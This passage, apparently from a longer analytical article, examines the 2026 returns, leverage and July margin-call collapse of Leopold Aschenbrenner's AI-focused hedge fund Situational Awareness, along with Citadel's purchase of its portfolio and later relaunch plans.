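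Leverage could explain most of the difference between 93% and 439%. AI World puts the fund's leverage at close to four but doesn't say how it changed over time. An investor who borrowed $3 for every $1 of their own in January 2026 and put it all into the semiconductor index would have made about 372% by the end of June, before interest and fees. This comparison is rough because the fund also owned Anthropic shares, which banks are unlikely to lend against, and put options that would have lost value as chip shares rose.

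There is also good evidence that the fund picked stocks well. On 31 March it owned 1.14 million Sandisk shares, worth about $635 each. By 30 June each share was worth almost $2,300, according to Aschenbrenner's filing. If the fund kept all of those shares, they gained about $1.9 billion in three months. Its gain on Micron is harder to estimate. Micron's stock rose 242% in the quarter, but the fund started with only 17,400 shares, along with both call and put options, so it may have bought most of its 4.8 million shares after much of the rise. The bet against software added little, since AI World finds that software shares fell only about 4% between January 2025 and July 2026.

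A more exact split would require monthly figures for the fund's capital, and the published figures conflict. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness built major Micron and Sandisk positions before July tech rout*, citing Bloomberg, says the fund's holdings in the two memory stocks were worth about $11 billion on 30 June, or roughly a quarter of net assets, which implies net assets of about $44 billion. But the fund reportedly managed just over $20 billion around the end of May, and a 46% gain would bring that to only about $30 billion.

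### Foresight, or luck and borrowed money

The case for Aschenbrenner's foresight rests partly on timing. He described the coming shortage of power and chips before he had a fund, and he bought SK Hynix within weeks of taking investors' money. Graham Duncan, an investor in the fund and an adviser to it, points to January 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek triggered a sell-off in AI shares. Aschenbrenner and Shulman had been following DeepSeek, considered the sell-off an overreaction and bought. The fund lost money at first but soon recovered. Duncan is not a neutral judge, but Jane Street, a trading firm that rarely gives money to outside managers, also invested.

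Skeptics point to the fund's bet on Intel, which made up nearly half of everything in its filing for the first quarter of 2025, through call options on $459 million of shares. The shares climbed that summer after the US government and then Nvidia invested in the company, events that don't follow from trends in computing power. The fund's other successes, Sandisk, SK Hynix, Bloom Energy and CoreWeave, all benefit from the same spending on data centers, so their gains are closer to one correct prediction than to four.

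Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, argues that a 439% return in six months is itself a sign of luck and excessive borrowing. He uses a result from 1956 by John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs. A portfolio that loses 50% has to double to recover, and leverage makes such losses larger. With leverage L, the long-run growth rate is roughly:

growth = Lm − ½L²σ²

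Here m is the portfolio's expected yearly return above the interest on cash, and σ (sigma) is its volatility, or how widely its returns vary. Growth is fastest when L equals m/σ² and falls to zero at twice that level. Brown generously assumes an expected return of 40% and volatility of 50%, which makes the best leverage 1.6. The other rows below show what his assumptions imply for different amounts of borrowing if the fund constantly adjusts its loans and its lenders never force it to sell.

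| Leverage | Typical half-year result | Chance of gaining 439% or more in a half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15% | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.6 | +17% | about 1 in 280 |
| 3.2 | 0% | about 1 in 15 |
| 4 | −18% | about 1 in 11 |

On these assumptions, a fund with leverage of four typically loses money, but it is far more likely than a prudent fund to report a spectacular half-year. An investor who sees only the 439% return therefore has more reason to suspect heavy borrowing than exceptional skill.

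The argument depends on the 40%, however. By the same formula, leverage of four is the best choice if the portfolio's expected return is 100% a year above cash. Someone certain that AGI was close and that markets had missed it might expect that return, and chip shares did return 93% in six months. But Aschenbrenner had told Patel that the firm needed to survive a few bad calls, and with leverage of four, a single bad call could ruin it.

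Other professionals were becoming more cautious about memory chips. Benzinga's *David Tepper Cuts Micron Stake, Exits SanDisk as Appaloosa Goes Big* (2026) reports that Tepper's hedge fund sold over 41% of its Micron shares and all its Sandisk shares in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter, Aschenbrenner more than doubled his holding of Sandisk and gave up the puts.

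## The July 2026 collapse and what followed

The fund had given up its puts, so it entered July 2026 with no disclosed protection against a fall in chip shares. July was the semiconductor sector's worst month since 2002. Investors worried about AI companies' spending, borrowing costs and limited returns so far. By 30 July, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave had each fallen more than 35% that month, according to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026).

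The fund's bets against software companies, which should have offset some of this loss, added to it. The Free Press reports that over two weeks in mid- to late July, most of the AI stocks Aschenbrenner favored fell more than 30%, while the software stocks he had shorted rose by a similar amount. If both groups moved 30%, a fund that held $200 of the AI stocks and was short $100 of the software stocks would have lost $60 on its shares and another $30 on its shorts.

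### How a margin call feeds on itself

Hedge funds borrow from prime brokers, banks that lend against a fund's securities and hold them as collateral. When the securities fall in value, the bank makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. A fund without spare cash has to sell assets to meet it. The table shows what happens to a fund with $100 of capital and leverage of three when its holdings fall by 20%.

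| | Holdings | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $300 | $200 | $100 | 3 |
| After a 20% fall | $240 | $200 | $40 | 6 |
| After selling half of what is left | $120 | $80 | $40 | 3 |

The fall costs the fund 60% of its capital and doubles its leverage, because its debt stays the same while its capital shrinks. To bring its leverage back to three, the fund must sell half of its remaining holdings, assuming it can sell at the market price. If selling quickly means accepting 10% less, it has to sell $171 of its $240 in holdings, and it ends up with $23 of capital instead of $40. Heavy selling also lowers the price of the shares the fund keeps, which can set off another margin call.

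The same rule makes a fund buy when prices rise. After a 20% gain, the fund in the example would have $160 of capital and leverage of 2.25, so it would need to buy $120 of shares to return to three. Funds that follow such a rule push prices up in a boom as well as down in a crash.

### The last week of July

Aschenbrenner told investors about the losses in a letter on Friday 24 July. Kim (2026) recounts in *The Big Lesson from the Implosion* that several of the fund's largest positions fell by 30% or more in the next three trading days. Kim thinks rival funds heard about the letter and tried to force Aschenbrenner to sell. Roytburg (2026), in a Fortune article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that rivals worked out what he owned and shorted it. His fame had led small investors to copy his filings, and it now helped short sellers find targets. Aschenbrenner complained of adverse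 trading in stocks associated with the fund, and compared the result to a bank run.

By Wednesday 29 July, Aschenbrenner was trying to raise cash from the fund's private holdings. He approached the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks about buying stakes, including $3.5 billion of the fund's Anthropic shares, but the deal fell through. Meanwhile, the fund's brokers were offering its public positions to other investors. Talks with two hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium, went on well past midnight. Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, Citadel bought most of the public portfolio at a reported discount of more than 10% to market prices, and Aschenbrenner used the money to repay his lenders.

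Accounts differ on how much Aschenbrenner sold. CNBC first reported that the fund had left the stock market altogether. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, say that Citadel took only the stocks financed with borrowed money and the fund kept the rest. The fund also kept its Anthropic stake. Hedgeweek's *When leverage becomes systemic* values the public portfolio at $16 billion, so a 10% discount on all of it would have cost about $1.6 billion.

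The banks had good reason to want a single buyer. In 2021, the investment firm Archegos failed after making concentrated bets with borrowed money. According to the finance blog Streetwise Professor, its brokers agreed to sell its holdings slowly, but Morgan Stanley broke the agreement by selling $5 billion of them, and the others rushed to follow. Each bank gains by selling first, even though all of them do better if nobody hurries. As the only owner, Citadel did not have to race other sellers.

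### How big the fund was, and how much it had borrowed

Reports of the fund's peak size range from $20 billion to $45 billion, and they don't all measure the same thing. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) uses the word "assets", which could mean either the investors' capital or everything the fund owned, including what it bought with loans.

| Size | Source | What the figure means |
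|---|---|---|
| Well over $20 billion | Zuckerman and colleagues | Assets under management, probably capital in late spring |
| $24 billion | Faber | Not stated |
| $45 billion | Son | "Assets" at the July peak |
| $45 billion | Kim, quoting CNBC | Net asset value on 1 July, which means capital |
| $45 billion | Roytburg | Capital |

The fund had about $10 billion left after losing 67% in July, which implies capital of about $30 billion at the end of June. Its June gain implies the same figure. If it had started July with $45 billion, it would have had about $15 billion left. Bloomberg's report on the memory stocks supports the $45 billion figure, so the question is still open, but the returns make $30 billion more likely.

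Most reports put the fund's leverage at up to four, or 400%. Roytburg describes it as three to four dollars borrowed for every dollar of capital, which would make total holdings four to five times capital. Neither figure can be right for the whole fund throughout July, because its main stocks fell by more than 25%, and at leverage of four it would have lost all its capital. If its positions moved against it by 35% on average, a 67% loss implies leverage of about two, or about two and a half if it kept selling to hold leverage steady. The higher figures may refer only to the public portfolio, or to a peak before the fund began selling.

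### The results, and who got them

Aschenbrenner wrote to investors again on 30 July, in a letter that Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters saw. "We let you down this month," he told them. He reported that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year and had removed all its leverage. According to a later letter, described in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, the fund lost 65% in the third quarter and was up 88.5% for the year to September, both after fees.

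These figures fit the 439% gain for the first half, which turned $100 invested on 1 January into $539 by the end of June. A 67% loss leaves $178, close to the reported 80% gain, and a 65% loss leaves $189, which matches the reported 88.5% gain. The fund therefore gained about 5% in August and September together.

Few investors earned exactly the published return, because it depends on when they joined.

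| Money invested | Value of each $100 at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $570 |
| Start of 2026 | $189 |
| End of May 2026 | $51 |
| End of June 2026 | $35 |

Private funds use a notice called Form D to tell the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) how much they have raised. The fund reported a total of $1.76 billion in March and $4.35 billion in September, so about $2.6 billion, or 60% of what it had raised since 2024, arrived between the two notices. The September notice doesn't give the date of each investment. If all $2.6 billion had arrived at the end of May, it would have lost about $1.3 billion by the end of September. If it had arrived a month later, it would have lost about $1.7 billion. Money that came in April may have done better, and any that came after July missed the crash.

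None of this affects the fund's published record, which weights every month equally, whether the fund was managing a few hundred million dollars or $30 billion. Investors as a group probably still came out ahead. The fund kept about $10 billion, more than twice the $4.35 billion on the form, although investors may have put in more through other vehicles. Most of the money lost in July was profit from earlier months.

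Jane Street's result differed widely from the headline figure. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, report that its stake in the fund was flat for the year through July, though still up over the life of the investment. If Jane Street earned the same returns as the fund, it must have added money during 2026. For example, an investor who had $100 in the fund at the start of the year and added $116 at the end of June would have broken even by the end of July. The fund and bad bets on Asian shares both contributed to Jane Street's $15 billion loss that month.

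### From no borrowing to talks about more

In his July letter, Aschenbrenner took full responsibility and said the fund would stop using bank loans to finance its investments. According to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner commits to rebuilding after Situational Awareness suffers sharp July drawdown*, he wrote that the fund had to be able to survive severe market stress. He had told Patel much the same in 2024.

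Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) report in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that the SEC sent subpoenas to large banks in August about the fund's trading. The fund said it would cooperate and that regulators could be expected to look closely at any fund with such large gains or losses. Such an inquiry can end without any action. *JPMorgan curbed lending to Situational Awareness after AI losses, source says*, a Reuters story from 11 September carried by KSL, reports that JPMorgan had ended its lending to the fund, while Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America remained its brokers.

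The fund was soon buying again. On 6 August, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new $400 million bet. By 30 September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, the fund owned more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. The fund also had about $90 million in four other companies, including CleanSpark and IREN, and held call options on Nebius, Sandisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory stocks.

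AI shares fell again in October, when SharonAI lost 58%, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%. The fund's reported results stop at the end of September, and it may have sold before the fall. If it kept its SharonAI shares throughout October, it lost about $255 million on them. That is about 2.5% of a $10 billion fund, so without leverage, even a worse fall than July's in its largest disclosed holding would have done little damage. The call options could have added to the loss, but by no more than the fund paid for them.

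Even so, Aschenbrenner was soon discussing a return to borrowing. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which relays a Financial Times report of 19 November, says he had talked to banks and investors about a "Situational Awareness 2.0" with new loans and perhaps new money in 2027. One of the banks was Jefferies, which had earlier refused to act as prime broker because of concerns about how the fund hedged. The fund had grown to about 30 employees, up from eight in a June filing, and was looking for a chief risk officer. Neither the borrowing nor the fundraising was final.

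The investor letter with the third-quarter results describes a more measured approach to risk, with more emphasis on avoiding catastrophic losses. It also says that after Anthropic's initial public offering, about 70% of the portfolio was in listed companies and 30% in private ones. The date of that offering is unclear. The article of 19 November describes it as still to come, with a target valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but the 26 November article on the letter treats it as complete. If both were up to date, Anthropic went public during the week between them.

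The offering also explains how a fund whose holdings the earlier article calls mostly private could be 70% public a week later. Its Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $5 billion, close to half of its assets, and listing the company moves that stake from private to public without the fund buying anything. Aschenbrenner said the fund might reduce its holding, though he remained very positive about Anthropic at the offering price.

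### Limits of arbitrage

Aschenbrenner's July letter said he was still "very optimistic" and that the businesses he owned were getting stronger as their shares fell. If he was right, the fund had to sell its shares just when they were the best bargain. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained how this can happen in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). The people who correct wrong prices are mostly specialists investing other people's money. Their investors can't easily tell whether a loss means that the manager was wrong or that a cheap asset has become cheaper, so they withdraw money after losses. The manager then has least to invest when prices are furthest from the truth. In the simplest version of their model:

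F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

F₁ and F₂ are the money the manager controls before and after the price changes from p₁ to p₂, and D₁ is the amount invested in the underpriced asset. The parameter a measures how strongly investors react to results. Suppose a manager has $100, all of it invested, and the price falls by 20%. If a is 1, investors neither add nor withdraw money, and the manager has $80 left. If a is 3, they withdraw $40, leaving $40. A fund with leverage of three would also have $40 left after the same fall, but its investors would have lost $60, whereas investors in the model lose $20 and withdraw the other $40.

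The pressure on Situational Awareness came from lenders and short sellers. No report describes a rush of withdrawals by investors. There is fairly good evidence that the resulting sales pushed prices too low. On 29 July, Microsoft reported that Azure had grown 43%, against the 40% analysts expected, which was good news for companies that supply computing power. Kim noticed that during those weeks, many AI stocks rose briefly on strong results and then fell sharply. After news of the sale came out on 30 July, many of the same stocks jumped 15–25%. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) attributes the rally to the removal of a forced seller.

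Citadel profited quickly. Its flagship fund rose 5.9% in one of its best months in years, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*. A share bought at 10% below the market price gains 28–39% if the market price then rises 15–25%. Part of that gain compensated Citadel for taking on billions of dollars of volatile positions overnight without knowing that prices would recover. Situational Awareness could not have earned the same gain by waiting a day, because prices rose on the news that it had finished selling.

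An opinion article in Newsday argues that how an investor sizes and finances a trade matters more than being right. Citadel probably had more total exposure than Situational Awareness, but it spread its positions over thousands of securities and cut managers' positions quickly when they lost money. Kim's figures also suggest that borrowing did more damage than stock picking. Even after July's losses, Nebius, Bloom Energy and Sandisk were up well over 100% for the year on average, more than the fund. But Kim chose those three stocks after seeing their returns, and an investor who didn't borrow would also have missed much of the 439% gain.

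October's falls make the July evidence harder to interpret. Citadel had already taken over the leveraged positions by then, so the fund's July margin calls can't explain why AI shares dropped again. Investors were reconsidering what the shares were worth and how companies would pay for new data centers. That suggests prices before July, and perhaps after the rebound, had been too high. It doesn't prove that Citadel also overpaid, since shares can fall a long way in October and still trade higher than at the end of July. New information could also have justified lower prices in the autumn even if the earlier prices were reasonable. Nebius, for instance, fell more than 16% in a day after a disappointing annual forecast.

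The 15–25% rebound is therefore decent evidence that forced selling made some AI shares too cheap for a few days. It is little evidence for or against Aschenbrenner's claim, which is about a much larger pricing error that lasts for years.
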